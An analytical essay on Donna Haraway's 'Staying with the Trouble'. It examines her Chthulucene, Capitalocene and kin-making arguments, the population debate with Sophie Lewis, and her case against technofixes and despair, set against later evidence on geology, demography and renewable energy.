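# Donna Haraway's Staying with the Trouble: against technofixes and "game over" despair

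## What the book is and what it responds to

Donna Haraway's *Staying with the Trouble* (Duke University Press, 2016) is about how to live and act amid ecological destruction. The "Chthulucene" of its subtitle, *Making Kin in the Chthulucene*, is Haraway's name for an ongoing time in which humans and other beings live and die together on a damaged earth. The damage includes climate change, mass extinction, toxic chemicals, emptied rivers and genocide. Haraway wrote against two common responses to it, the faith that technology will come to the rescue and the conviction that the game is already over. "Staying with the trouble" means responding to damage in the present without relying on either belief. She offers it as a stance rather than a programme, and spends much of the book building a vocabulary for it.

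Haraway, an American born in 1944, trained as a biologist. She studied zoology and philosophy at Colorado College and took a doctorate in biology at Yale in 1972. She taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, from 1980 until she retired, and is professor emerita in its History of Consciousness Department. Two essays made her name. In "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) she used the cyborg, a fusion of human and machine, to unsettle oppositions such as nature and culture or male and female. In "Situated Knowledges" (1988) she argued that people always know the world from a particular position, and that an honest account of it begins by acknowledging that position. She does not hold that all claims are equally true. As the philosopher Jos de Mul said in a speech printed in Stichting Praemium Erasmianum's *Annual Report Erasmus Prize 2025* (2026), Haraway thinks there is a real world and people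 can know it, though always from a particular place. This matters for *Staying with the Trouble* because the book relies on ecology and evolutionary biology, and its argument would fail if she took them for mere opinion.

Haraway is now read well beyond universities. In May 2025 the Venice Architecture Biennale gave her its Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement. In La Biennale di Venezia's *The 2025 Lion awards for Architecture* (2025), the curator Carlo Ratti praised her for imagining alternative worlds and new forms of kinship. As her vocabulary has spread, people have sometimes used it loosely. In the same piece, Ratti traced the word "Chthulucene" to the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, a derivation Haraway (2015) had expressly ruled out in *Anthropocene, Capitalocene, Plantationocene, Chthulucene*.

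### How Haraway put the book together

The book has an introduction and eight chapters. Many of the chapters began as lectures or workshops, and Haraway had already published most of them in some form.

| Chapter | Matter | Earlier form |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Playing String Figures with Companion Species | Pigeons as racing birds, wartime spies, research partners and pests | Essay in French, 2014 |
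| 2. Tentacular Thinking | Names for the present epoch; living systems as joint products | Essay in French, 2015, heavily revised |
| 3. Sympoiesis | Symbiosis in biology; art and activism in four damaged places | Much shorter version, then forthcoming in a collection |
| 4. Making Kin | Kinship and human numbers | Journal commentary, 2015 |
| 5. Awash in Urine | Estrogen drugs that connect Haraway, her dog and farmed horses | Journal article, 2012 |
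| 6. Sowing Worlds | Ants, acacia seeds and the fiction of Ursula K. Le Guin | Book chapter, 2013 |
| 7. A Curious Practice | The philosopher Vinciane Despret's way of studying animals | Journal article, 2015 |
| 8. The Camille Stories | Fiction about five generations of a child joined with monarch butterflies | None |

Only "The Camille Stories" is wholly new. Haraway wrote the pieces over several years for different audiences, including women's studies scholars, environmental humanists and French-speaking philosophers of animal life. This limits how far one can read the book as a single argument. She takes much the same stance toward a new case each time, using the key terms slightly differently, and the later chapters do not build on results from the earlier ones.

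The chapters are sometimes inconsistent with each other. In chapter 2, Haraway writes that if people could have only one word for the present, it would have to be "Capitalocene". In the 2015 essay that became chapter 4, she suggests that "the Dithering", a label from a Kim Stanley Robinson novel, might be more apt than either "Anthropocene" or "Capitalocene". She is half joking, but a critic should check the other chapters before treating any one sentence as her settled view. The introduction does the most to unify the book, because in it she sets out the attitudes she rejects and explains how each chapter relates to her alternative.

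### The Anthropocene and the Capitalocene

The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch defined by human impact on the earth. By Haraway's account, the University of Michigan ecologist Eugene Stoermer seems to have coined the word in the early 1980s to refer to growing evidence that human activity was transforming the planet. It became famous in 2000, when he and the Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that a new epoch had replaced the Holocene, which began about twelve thousand years ago at the end of the last ice age.

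Scholars disagree about when the Anthropocene started. Most scientists who use the term have placed its start in the late eighteenth century, the time of coal and the steam engine. Will Steffen and colleagues argued for about 1950, when many measures of human activity and environmental change began to climb steeply together. Others go back to the first human hunters. The choice matters because starting the epoch with coal implies that a particular industry and the societies that built it are to blame, while starting it with the hunters implies that the whole species is.

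People who use the rival name "Capitalocene" blame capitalism and date the beginning to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, well before steam power, when plantations, slavery, mining for precious metals and the felling of great forests rearranged land and labour across oceans. In the notes to *Tentacular Thinking*, the e-flux magazine version of chapter 2, Haraway quotes the historian Jason Moore, who estimates that forest clearance in the Vistula Basin and Brazil's Atlantic rainforest during the long seventeenth century was five to ten times larger and faster than any in medieval Europe.

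Andreas Malm, then a graduate student, proposed the word "Capitalocene" at a seminar in Lund, Sweden, in 2009. Jason Moore heard it there and developed the idea. Haraway started using the word independently in public lectures in 2012, and she credits both men. In her notes, she admits to a "small fit of individualist pique" when somebody asked whom she got the term from, and wonders why scholars so often ask women which male writers they are indebted to. She has objections to both "Anthropocene" and "Capitalocene" but continues to use them, and adds "Chthulucene" as a third name.

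### Sympoiesis

The quarrel over names rests on a claim about living things. Haraway thinks the best current biology can no longer work with the common picture of a self-contained organism with an environment added around it. She proposes *sympoiesis*, or "making-with", in its place. The word contrasts with *autopoiesis*, or "self-making", the systems theory term for a system that produces and maintains itself within its own boundary. Haraway was already using "sympoiesis" when Katie King, a former student, told her that Beth Dempster had suggested it in a 1998 master's thesis in environmental studies.

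Dempster described an autopoietic system as one that sets its own boundaries in space and time, tends to have central control, and holds itself steady in predictable ways. A sympoietic system does not set its own boundaries. Its components share information and control, and it evolves, sometimes with surprising results. Dempster argued that researchers often mistake sympoietic systems for autopoietic ones.

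A coral reef illustrates the difference. Reef-building coral is an animal, a small relative of the jellyfish, that lives in partnership with photosynthetic algae. The algae feed the animal, which shelters them, and many other species live on and around the reef they build. It is hard to identify a self-producing unit here. The animal cannot survive for long without its algae, no part of the reef directs the rest, and the whole depends on the temperature and acidity of the water, which it does not control. Change can also be abrupt. When the ocean warms and acidifies, the coral bleaches and the algae die, followed by the animals and then the species that relied on them. Haraway includes people in the description, writing that at least 250 million depend directly on healthy reefs.

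The reef is strong evidence against the idea that an organism sustains itself alone. Haraway goes further, writing that making is partnered "all the way down", with no units that exist before they interact. The reef is weaker evidence for this claim, because a biologist can still tell the animal from the alga, and bleaching separates them. She presents sympoiesis as the right model if neither biology nor philosophy any longer supports the notion of independent organisms in environments. In chapter 2 she mostly assumes this condition holds and leaves the biology for chapter 3. She doesn't reject autopoiesis entirely. She grants that autopoietic systems are neither closed nor deterministic, which is kinder than Dempster's description, but judges them "not quite good enough" as models of a mortal world.

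### Response-ability and making kin

If nothing makes itself, people have to work out how to act among the others they depend on. Haraway calls this skill *response-ability*, the capacity to respond, and says people must cultivate it. In her Erasmus Prize acceptance speech, printed by Stichting Praemium Erasmianum, she described it as the capacity "to be present to what our times and situations demand of us".

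This differs from responsibility in the sense of blame or assigned duty. Haraway's main negative example is Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whose trial the political philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on. Arendt saw in him a man who did not think. Following the scholar Valerie Hartouni's reading of Arendt, Haraway stresses that duty and function mattered to Eichmann, and that he carried out his responsibilities. But he could not bring to mind anything outside himself, and he treated taking part in genocide as business as usual. Haraway asks, without asserting it, whether people who look away from mass extinction are his heirs. The comparison is severe, because Eichmann organised killings and most of those people have done nothing similar.

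Her positive examples are more modest. She takes one from the philosopher Thom van Dooren, who studied the programme to save the North American whooping crane. Keeping the species alive has meant captivity, surrogate breeding and death for individual birds. Van Dooren does not conclude that the conservationists should stop. For Haraway, response-ability here includes remembering the harm the rescue does and who suffers it, especially when the rescue succeeds.

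*Making kin* is about whom one answers to. Haraway wants "kin" to cover lasting obligations to other people and other creatures as well as ties of ancestry, and she calls unexpected kin "oddkin". She learned from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern that "relatives" in British English first meant logical relations and came to mean family members only in the seventeenth century. But Haraway also holds that all earthlings are kin in the deepest sense, and if so, kinship alone cannot settle which obligations come first. She partly concedes this in the introduction, where she asks which ties people must cut as well as which they must make.

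Haraway's slogan "Make Kin Not Babies!" also has a demographic aim. She hopes that the human population, on course for about eleven billion near the end of this century, might fall to two or three billion over a couple of hundred years. She insists that whether to have a child remains the woman's decision. She reports that her own allies on the left hear racism and neo-imperialism in the "not babies" half of the slogan, and asks, "who can blame them?" But she replies that blaming capitalism alone will not make the problem of human numbers go away.

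### String figures and SF

Haraway compares thinking to making string figures, as in the children's game of cat's cradle. One player holds out a pattern of string stretched between two hands, and another lifts it off, making a new pattern to hold out in turn. Haraway quotes the Belgian philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who observes that the players take turns being passive. The one holding still has to trust the other to take the string, and the one who takes it owes a kind of loyalty but not obedience. In the same way, people receive ideas they did not create, alter them and pass them on, and each person is responsible for what happens to an idea while they hold it. Haraway treats the invention of the term "Capitalocene" as a round of this game.

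String figures are also one of the things Haraway abbreviates as "SF", along with science fiction, speculative fabulation, speculative feminism, science fact and "so far". Speculative fabulation means making up stories to think about possible worlds. Haraway uses the shared initials as a joke, but also to make a claim about method, that facts and invented stories need each other and both need feminism. In chapter 6, for instance, she puts the biologist Deborah Gordon's work on ant colonies next to a Le Guin story in which scholars decipher writing on acacia seeds. She uses such images as tools for thinking. In *Donna Haraway, philosopher*, Pérez-Lanzac (2026) reported Haraway as saying that she thinks by putting herself in the position of decomposing matter.

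Haraway mixes science with myth, and readers have to separate the two. Within a few pages, she uses both the finding that coral bleaches in warming water and the Greek myth that coral sprang from Medusa's blood to make the reef matter to the reader, but only the bleaching is evidence about reefs.

Haraway relies on stories and figures far more than deduction because she holds that the stories people tell shape what they can notice and do. Her model is Le Guin's "carrier bag" theory of storytelling. In the old tale of the hunter, one hero acts and everything else is a prop, an obstacle or prey. A story built like a bag has room for many actors, including the hunter. Haraway disagrees with the French philosopher Bruno Latour for a similar reason. Latour also wanted new stories about the earth, but he described the conflict over its future as a war in which trials of strength decide who has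 authority. Haraway accepts much of his analysis but objects that the war story keeps everyone inside the hunter's tale, still focused on who beats whom.

That argument rests on a premise about what stories do to people, which Haraway illustrates many times but rarely defends against skeptics. Even friendly reviewers noticed how little direction the book gives. On its page for *Staying with the Trouble*, Duke University Press quotes a review in *American Ethnologist* in which Caterina Scaramelli warned that readers "may not find clear road maps" for political struggle. To test Haraway's position, readers first have to reconstruct it by finding the claim inside each figure and working out what would count against that claim.

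## The Chthulucene as an alternative to the Anthropocene and the Capitalocene

In chapter 2, Haraway lists eight numbered, overlapping objections to the word "Anthropocene". They come down to three complaints: the word names the wrong agent, relies on a poor theory of separate individuals, and belongs to a story that ends badly.

| Complaint | Haraway's numbered objections |
|---|---|
| Wrong agent | (2) "Species Man" does not make history. (3) Neither does man plus his tools. (8) The word makes most sense to intellectuals in wealthy classes and regions, and little to many others, especially Indigenous peoples. |
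| Separate individuals | (6) The thinking behind it assumes self-contained units in competition. (7) Its sciences lean on restrictive systems theories and on the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century union of Darwin and genetics, which she thinks copes badly with symbiosis and microbes. |
| Bad ending | (1) The myth of Man ends in "double death", the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose's term for killing that also destroys life's capacity to go on. (4) That kind of History should give way to stories of the earth with many actors. (5) Its institutions tend to be top-heavy and bureaucratic, and revolt needs other stories. |

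The complaint about individuals is the weakest reason to reject a name. A geologist could accept sympoiesis and still want a word for the layer of plutonium and plastic people have left in the mud. The biology is also less settled than Haraway's wording suggests. She reports in a note that biologists she relies on could not agree at a workshop how far symbiosis requires a break with standard evolutionary theory, so one of them, Scott Gilbert, wrote a separate paper with two colleagues.

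Her point about whose word it is has better support. In Logic's 2019 interview *A Giant Bumptious Litter*, she gave the example of *sila*, an Inuktitut word that English speakers translate as "weather" but covers much more. A scientist from the south who arrives to study sea ice under the heading "climate change" can miss the categories local people use. The complaint about the ending mostly concerns the mood the word encourages, especially defeatism.

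### Who changed the earth

Historical evidence bears most directly on the objection to naming humanity as the agent. Haraway points to the sugar plantations, slavery and mining that came before the steam engine. Saying that "humanity" cleared the land makes an enslaved cane cutter the plantation owner's partner. The example also counts against the idea that environmental destruction began with a machine.

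Haraway also calls this history the *Plantationocene*, a name she and five other scholars came up with in October 2014 during a recorded conversation at Aarhus University in Denmark. She uses it for the conversion of farms, pastures and forests into enclosed plantations, worked by slaves or other exploited people usually brought from elsewhere. She thinks this process continues in factory meat production, single-crop agribusiness and oil palm. She also calls the slave plantation the "model and motor" of the coal-burning factory. In a later interview, Next Nature's *Beyond the Cyborg Manifesto*, she explained the link through the plantation's bookkeeping, division of labour and control over how people and plants reproduced. Historians still argue about how much slavery contributed to industrialisation, and Haraway asserts the link more than she defends it.

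The plantations show that the species did not act as one, but not that capitalism is the whole cause. Soviet planners drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton, with no private owners involved. Haraway grants that people have always had planetary effects and that those of farming were huge. She is concerned with when a difference in scale and speed becomes a difference in kind. Where that point falls depends on the question being asked. Most of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has entered the air since 1950, so a scientist dating the physical change has reason to look later than the plantations, while a historian asking how it came about has reason to look earlier.

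By 2019 Haraway had warmed a little to "Anthropocene". She told Logic that the term had been a "fertile container" for work among artists, scientists and activists. Her main regret was that it makes destruction look like something the human species cannot stop doing, when she thinks it came from about five hundred years of particular history. She said her scientist friends agree with much of that history but still think in terms of the species.

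### For and against "Capitalocene"

Haraway prefers "Capitalocene" if there must be a single word, because it directs attention to arrangements that particular people made. She cites Michael Klare, a professor of peace and security studies, who found that companies and governments were investing heavily in renewable energy while also pursuing every deposit of oil and gas they could reach. Burning fuel was melting Arctic ice, which opened new tanker routes and access for drilling. If the only obstacle were a lack of better machines, one would expect the new energy to replace the old. Haraway also cites Brad Werner, a complex systems engineer who told the American Geophysical Union in 2012 that global capitalism was making the relation between people and planet dangerously unstable.

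Haraway disagrees with Marxists who tell this story as a law of history, with capitalism as a necessary stage on the way to something else. Told that way, she writes, "Capitalocene" deserves "the same or fiercer criticisms" as "Anthropocene", because it too has one giant actor and a plot that nobody can change. She thinks people and other beings made capitalism through particular relations and must unmake it the same way. She draws on Philippe Pignarre and Isabelle Stengers, who argue that if denouncing capitalism worked, capitalism would have disappeared long ago. Billions of people, including Haraway, still assent to it every day through what they do.

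I would not rely heavily on the inference from "people made it" to "people can unmake it". People built the fossil fuel economy choice by choice, and leaving it is still very hard because homes, jobs and pensions now depend on it. But Haraway needs only the smaller claim that no law of history makes leaving it impossible.

### What "Chthulucene" means

Haraway forms "Chthulucene" from two Greek roots. *Khthôn* means earth, and the related adjective, the source of English "chthonic", describes things in or under the earth and the seas. *Kainos*, the source of the "-cene" in "Holocene", means new or recent. Haraway takes it to suggest a thick present, full of inheritances and of things just starting. Her "chthonic ones" are earthly powers and creatures, and she favors those with tentacles. They include Medusa, the Andean earth goddess Pachamama, octopuses and corals.

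The middle of "Chthulucene" comes from the name of a spider, *Pimoa cthulhu*, which lives under stumps in the redwood forests of northern California, not far from Haraway's home. Gustavo Hormiga, the scientist who named it, took the first part from the language of the Goshute people of Utah and had Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu in mind for the second. Haraway changes *cthulhu* to *chthulu*, to match "chthonic", and says she is rescuing the spider from Lovecraft, whose monster she calls a misogynist and racial nightmare. She rejects Lovecraft's meaning but keeps some of his spelling, since the Greek roots alone would have produced something like "Chthonocene". Her own spelling varies, and chapter 2 also has "chthulhu".

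Haraway describes the Chthulucene as past, present and still to come, and says that it resists dating. By contrast, she thinks of the Anthropocene as a boundary, like the thin band in the rocks that marks the extinction of the dinosaurs. Her account of where the Anthropocene begins comes from the anthropologist Anna Tsing. During the Holocene, living things could recover from a fire or a drought because refuges survived from which they could spread again. The Anthropocene may begin where people have wiped out most of those refuges. Haraway wants to make the Anthropocene "as short/thin as possible" and to rebuild places of refuge.

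Haraway uses "Anthropocene" and "Capitalocene" for the destruction and its causes, and "Chthulucene" for the life that was there before, persists through it and may outlast it, so the three names are not alternatives for a single period. This makes "Chthulucene" hard to refute, since no date or rock sample could count against it. She also uses it for both the fact that people are one kind of actor among many and the task of living well with the others, though a person could accept the fact without taking on the task.

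### The geologists' vote

In March 2024 geologists on the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which is responsible for the most recent geological period, voted twelve to four against making the Anthropocene a formal epoch. A working group had proposed that it start in 1952, marked by plutonium that hydrogen bomb tests left in the mud of Crawford Lake, Ontario. The subcommission's chair disputed the procedure, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result.

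The vote against the proposal means that the present still officially belongs to the Holocene. Opponents of the proposal did not deny that people have transformed the planet, and the union expected the word "Anthropocene" to stay in wide use. The vote does not vindicate Haraway either, because the voters were not deciding whether the human species or capitalism was responsible. Some geologists share her doubts about a single recent starting point, because farming and forest clearance began thousands of years earlier. They would rather call the Anthropocene an event, but they mean a long and uneven one, whereas Haraway describes an abrupt boundary. Geologists could not vote on the Chthulucene in the same way, because no layer of rock marks it.

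### Whether the new name lets anyone off

In *Cthulhu plays no role for me*, published in Viewpoint Magazine in 2017, the feminist writer and geographer Sophie Lewis raises the Marxist question of what has become of capitalism in Haraway's account. Lewis, who says she first dared to read Marx because of Haraway, writes that Haraway's earlier cyborgs "knew who their enemies were". In *Staying with the Trouble*, she finds that systemic analysis gives way to a vague tentacularity that is everywhere at once. The changed spelling doesn't impress her, and she asks how many readers would notice it without a footnote. She also reports that in Fabrizio Terranova's documentary about Haraway, Haraway calls "Chthulucene" a kind of joke, because it too threatens to become too big.

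Haraway has an answer in chapter 2, though she wrote it before Lewis's essay. She writes that "Nothing is connected to everything; everything is connected to something." Some connections do harm, and one can find out which. She insists that what actual people do matters, and that they must side with some ways of living and not others. She also keeps using "Capitalocene", so the accusation against capitalism remains. I think this works for a reader who keeps all the names. "Chthulucene" by itself doesn't identify any company, state or class, so a reader who adopts only that word loses something that "Capitalocene" supplied.

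### Human numbers

Haraway's position is hardest to defend on population. A head count treats humanity as a single mass, which is her objection to "Anthropocene". She knows this, and calls "population" a category that states made for their own purposes. Yet she treats the rise to 11 billion people by 2100, 9 billion more than in 1950, as "almost certain". She refuses to attribute all of this growth to capitalism, though she says the rich burden the earth far more than the poor.

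Haraway's most concrete evidence is in a note about Madagascar. Farmers in the eastern rainforest clear a plot, grow rice on it and then leave it fallow to recover. A study she cites found that fallow periods had shrunk from 8–15 years to 3–5 over thirty years, and that land was passing from trees to shrubs to grass. The island had about 4 million people in 1950 and nearly 21 million in 2010, though she warns that the later figure was inferred because there had been no census since 1993. She puts much, but not all, of the blame on colonial rule, the state and private property. The case is fair where people live directly off the land, but it has much less bearing on climate change, because Malagasy rice farmers burn hardly any fossil fuel.

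The United Nations has also lowered its population forecast for 2100, from about 11.2 billion when Haraway was writing to about 10.2 billion in its 2024 projections, partly because birth rates in some of the largest countries, especially China, fell further than expected. The 2024 projections have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. "Almost certain" was therefore too strong, and growth may well end this century even if nobody takes up her slogan. This doesn't refute her argument, since she holds that even seven billion people make demands the earth cannot bear without immense damage.

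The proposals that accompany Haraway's slogan "Make Kin Not Babies!" are voluntary, because she opposes coercion and thinks it tends to backfire. She wants people to celebrate decisions not to have children, above all in rich, high-consuming places, and wants countries worried about low birth rates to welcome immigrants. She imagines a custom in which every new child has at least three committed parents. She writes that campaigns for more births should be in question "almost everywhere", where "almost" makes an exception for peoples who have suffered genocide and displacement.

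### The Camille Stories

The last chapter is a worked example of the Chthulucene in which the human population falls. It began at a writing workshop in Normandy in 2013, where the organisers asked Haraway, Terranova and Vinciane Despret to invent a baby and bring it through five generations. In Haraway's version, *The Camille Stories*, about three hundred people establish a town called New Gauley in West Virginia in 2020, on land wrecked by coal mining. It is one of many "Communities of Compost", whose members move to ruined places to repair them.

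A child born there by community decision has at least three parents, and the one who carries the pregnancy chooses a threatened animal as the child's lifelong partner. The first Camille's parent picks the monarch butterflies that migrate across North America. Before birth, Camille receives some of the monarch's genes for surface pattern and genes for tasting faint chemical signals in the wind. Camille's gut and mouth microbes are also altered to make it safe to taste milkweed, the poisonous plant that the caterpillars eat. Camille's skin is banded yellow and black in childhood and turns orange and black in adulthood. The butterflies get no human genes. The butterflies' human partners have the job of protecting the plants, forests and routes that the migration needs.

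| Camille | Born (world population) | Died (world population) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025 (8 billion) | 2100 (10 billion) | Works along the monarchs' routes north of Mexico |
| 2 | 2085 (9.5 billion) | 2185 (8 billion) | Learns from Mazahua women in Mexico, for whom the returning monarchs are the souls of the dead |
| 3 | 2170 (8.5 billion) | 2270 (6 billion) | Tries to make peace between people who have animal partners and people who do not |
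| 4 | 2255 (6.5 billion) | 2355 (3.5 billion) | Sees the monarch migrations die out |
| 5 | 2340 (4 billion) | 2425 (3 billion) | Becomes a "Speaker for the Dead", who keeps lost species in memory |

Nobody in the story starts afresh, and no rescue comes. The settlers know their land is not empty. The butterflies disappear after three centuries of care, and more than half of the species alive in 2015 are gone by 2425. But in many places the soil, forests and water recover because people work on them.

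The story is weaker as demography. In its first century, New Gauley has 110 births and 200 deaths, and it keeps up its size because 175 migrants arrive while 50 people leave. Haraway simply states that the rest of the world copies such habits. She credits the communities with holding the world's population to 10 billion in 2100 instead of more than 11 billion, but the UN now expects a figure close to 10 billion without them.

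In New Gauley, nobody may force a person to bear a child or punish someone for having one without the community's agreement. But the community discourages such births, and the resulting children don't get animal partners. Haraway describes bullying, something like castes, and sometimes violence between those with partners and those without. The children with partners also have a grievance, a "lack of choice", because other people altered their bodies before they were born. Haraway says that every Camille story she writes "will make terrible political and ecological mistakes".

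Josef Barla (2025) raises a different worry about joining species. In *Wir sind nie Individuen gewesen* ("We have never been individuals"), he credits Haraway's stories with breaking with a racialised idea of the person. But he argues that her use of the biologist Lynn Margulis's idea of symbiosis risks bringing back an old racist fantasy of forbidden racial mixing at the level of cells.

### Lewis's critique and Haraway's later work

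Lewis mainly criticises the hope that human numbers might fall to two or three billion. In Viewpoint Magazine she asks how eight billion people could go "over the next century or so" without coercion or genocide, and complains that Haraway offers only a fable in reply. This is partly unfair, because Haraway writes of a couple of hundred years in chapter 4 and of four centuries in the story. The decline would not require violence either. If lifespans held steady and a generation lasted thirty years, going from 10 billion people in 2100 to 3 billion in 2400 would require each generation to be about 11 per cent smaller than the one before. That means just under 1.9 children per woman, more than women in most of Europe have now.

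Lewis's political objections are harder to answer. She accepts that feminist victories often lead to fewer births, and that fewer births would probably help the climate, but she rejects making a smaller population the goal. Governments and experts have long treated the fertility of poor, Black and brown women as the problem, and for the people targeted, having children has often been a form of resistance. Haraway says that feminists avoid the subject out of fear, and Lewis replies that they may have thought about it and refused. I find this persuasive, and the "almost" in "almost everywhere" is a small concession next to a worldwide target. Lewis is less convincing when she calls New Gauley "racially unmarked (i.e. white)", since Haraway gives its founders diverse racial heritages, though she does very little with them.

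In an interview with The Brooklyn Rail (2017), published some months after the critique, Haraway still listed "devastating increases in human numbers" among the world's troubles, but she tied them to inequality of wealth and consumption and listed racialised reproductive injustice next. The following year she and the sociologist Adele Clarke published the essay collection *Making kin not population* (Clarke and Haraway, 2018). In its title, "population" replaces "babies" as the thing to refuse.

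That moves the slogan towards one of her critics. In the notes to *Staying with the Trouble*, Haraway thanked the scholar Michelle Murphy for resisting her arguments about numbers, but added, "I still think they are necessary." Clarke and Haraway later placed Murphy's chapter, "Against Population, Towards Alterlife", directly after Haraway's own. Another chapter deals with East Asian countries where birth rates are extremely low and population growth is not the problem.

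In her 2019 interview with Logic, Haraway speaks of a "new fascist capitalism" and of struggles over pipelines, coal and water. This bears on Lewis's charge that Haraway had lost sight of the enemy, although the interview does not mention Lewis or give population figures. Talking later to Next Nature, Haraway still expected "maybe eleven billion" people and went on to ask how they would take care of each other.

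## Against technofixes and against "game over"

In her introduction, Haraway rejects two ways someone might respond to the prospect of eleven billion people on a planet that is losing its reefs and forests. One is faith in technofixes, the trust that a future invention will solve the problem. She finds this easy to dismiss and spends one paragraph on it. The other is giving up in the belief that it is already too late. She spends about a page on this because she thinks it is harder to dismiss and "probably even more destructive".

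### Waiting for technology

Haraway argues against technofixes mostly by comparison. She says that trusting technology to "somehow" rescue its "naughty but very clever children" amounts to the same thing as trusting God to rescue his disobedient ones, and she calls this faith comic. In both cases the help comes from outside, nobody can say how it will arrive, and the people waiting for it need not change how they live. So the faith does not rest on evidence, and it gives people an excuse to put off acting.

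A technological fix can still work. By the 1980s scientists had shown that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Companies developed substitutes, people kept their refrigerators, and the ozone layer is now recovering. This was close to a technofix in the full sense, but governments did more than wait for it. In 1987 they agreed to a treaty that made companies phase out the old gases.

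Straight after mocking technofixes, Haraway writes that it is still important to embrace "situated" technical projects, meaning ones rooted in particular places, and the people who work on them. They "are not the enemy", she says. In her 2019 interview with Logic, she called herself "very pro-technology" and gave re-engineered water systems and new kinds of mortgage as examples of what communities might need. She objected to fixes that have no connection to a place and depend on huge amounts of capital.

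She also blamed the wish for a fix on an inability to mourn. She gave the example of Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and people like him, summing up their attitude as "If it's broken, fix it." She argued that extinct species will not come back, so no repair can restore the earlier state of things.

Haraway objects both to waiting for rescue and to projects that ignore the people they affect. The comparison with religion supports only the first objection, and whether the second applies depends on the project.

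### PigeonBlog

Haraway's fullest example of a good technical project is PigeonBlog, in chapter 1. *Pigeonblog*, Beatriz da Costa's own account of the project, describes a collaboration between homing pigeons, artists, engineers and pigeon fanciers to collect air pollution data and make them public. Each bird wore a small backpack containing a GPS unit, a sensor for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, a thermometer and the working parts of a mobile phone, which sent the readings to a server. Anyone could watch the readings appear on an online map as the birds flew home.

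Official monitors in Southern California cost many thousands of dollars each. They stood at fixed points away from heavy traffic and above the height at which people breathe, and models estimated the pollution between them. A pigeon could sample the air along a whole route. Da Costa wanted a spectacle, because she thought that information on "how bad things are" easily gets lost among other news. She did not mean to replace the professionals, and the birds could not clean the air. She also pointed out that polluting plants often stand in poor and minority neighbourhoods, whose residents have the least means to fight them.

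The team designed the basic electronics in about three months, then took almost a year to make the pack small, comfortable and safe. Bob Matsuyama, a pigeon fancier and schoolteacher, helped them fit the pack and train the birds to balance. The pigeons flew in public three times in August 2006, once for a seminar at the University of California, Irvine, and twice at an arts festival in San Jose.

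People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) then tried to get the university to stop the project, arguing that da Costa was not running a proper scientific experiment and so nothing justified using the birds. Da Costa asked why work with animals should be less legitimate as politics or art than as science. Haraway takes her side, and suggests that play may allow something new because it has no fixed purpose. This is a fair answer to PETA's ranking of science above art, but it doesn't settle whether the birds minded. Haraway reports in a note that one team member found it hard to watch them ruffle their feathers in annoyance during fittings.

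An engineer from Texas also contacted da Costa about applying together for money from the Pentagon's research agency to develop small surveillance aircraft modelled on birds. Even a project that begins with great care for one place can give other people ideas for military uses.

PigeonBlog passes Haraway's test easily, partly because its aims were so modest. Haraway gives no evidence that it reduced pollution, and two of the three public flights took place about three hundred miles from Los Angeles. In *Telling Tales in Troubled Times*, a review of the book, Richard Iveson (2017) asked whether the local projects it describes could ever add up to global change. Haraway writes that obligations between species are "infectious, or they should be", and Iveson noticed that the first claim, a prediction, is different from the second, a wish.

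### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. At the end of chapter 2, Haraway condemns "technotheocratic geoengineering fixes" and "wallowing in despair" in one sentence, without discussing any particular geoengineering proposal. She was slightly more cautious when she told Logic that her objection to placeless technofixes seemed to cover "most" geoengineering.

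The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would probably cool the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put such particles there naturally and lowered temperatures by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. So Haraway cannot rely on the claim that the proposal would fail.

Better objections follow from her own premises. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans, so the coral reefs she writes about would get relief from heat but not from acid. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years. Spraying could also change rainfall for people who never agreed to it. In chapter 1 Haraway takes from Isabelle Stengers the principle that people should make decisions "in the presence of those who will bear their consequences". Nobody knows how to do that for the whole atmosphere.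 But burning coal fails the same test, so the principle alone isn't enough to decide whether a hotter world would be better or worse than one cooled by spraying.

Australian researchers have also tested a smaller scheme that sprays droplets of seawater over the Great Barrier Reef to brighten the clouds and shade the coral. This is a kind of geoengineering, but it is tied to a particular place and meant to protect creatures Haraway cares about, so it could well count as a situated project by her criteria. Those criteria help sort geoengineering proposals, but they don't justify rejecting all of them.

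### Renewable energy since 2015

Haraway was also doubtful about renewable energy. In chapter 2 she imagines a reader who hopes that new energy technology and pollution controls will at least reduce the burden of excess carbon, and she answers, "Not so." Her evidence, from Michael Klare, included an International Energy Agency forecast that investment in extracting and processing fossil fuels would total $22.87 trillion from 2012 to 2035, about three times the $7.32 trillion forecast for renewables, hydropower and nuclear power.

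The ratio has since reversed. According to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), clean energy will attract $2.2 trillion in 2026, almost double the investment in fossil fuels. The IEA's "clean energy" also includes grids, storage and efficiency, but that explains only part of the difference. Fossil fuel investment, which OGN's *Clean energy overtakes fossils in investment* puts at $1.2 trillion, is close to what the old forecast implied after adjusting for inflation, so the forecasters were mainly wrong about the alternatives.

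Electricity has changed most. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) found that renewables overtook coal in 2025. Molly Lempriere's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (2026) reported that wind and solar met 99 per cent of the growth in demand that year, and that generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2 per cent. Fossil generation had fallen before, but Ember says this was the first time that clean power caused the fall, rather than an economic crisis or another one-off event.

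Other uses of energy have changed much less. Wind and solar grew fivefold over the past decade, but Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* also shows that coal grew by 6 per cent, oil by 9 per cent and gas by 21 per cent. Fossil fuels still provide about 80 per cent of all energy, according to OGN.

Klare was therefore right that companies would pursue both kinds of energy at once. Haraway's "Not so" was too strong, because power stations would have burned more coal and gas without wind and solar. But solar power grew because governments subsidised expensive panels for decades and manufacturers kept cutting the cost, not because people waited.

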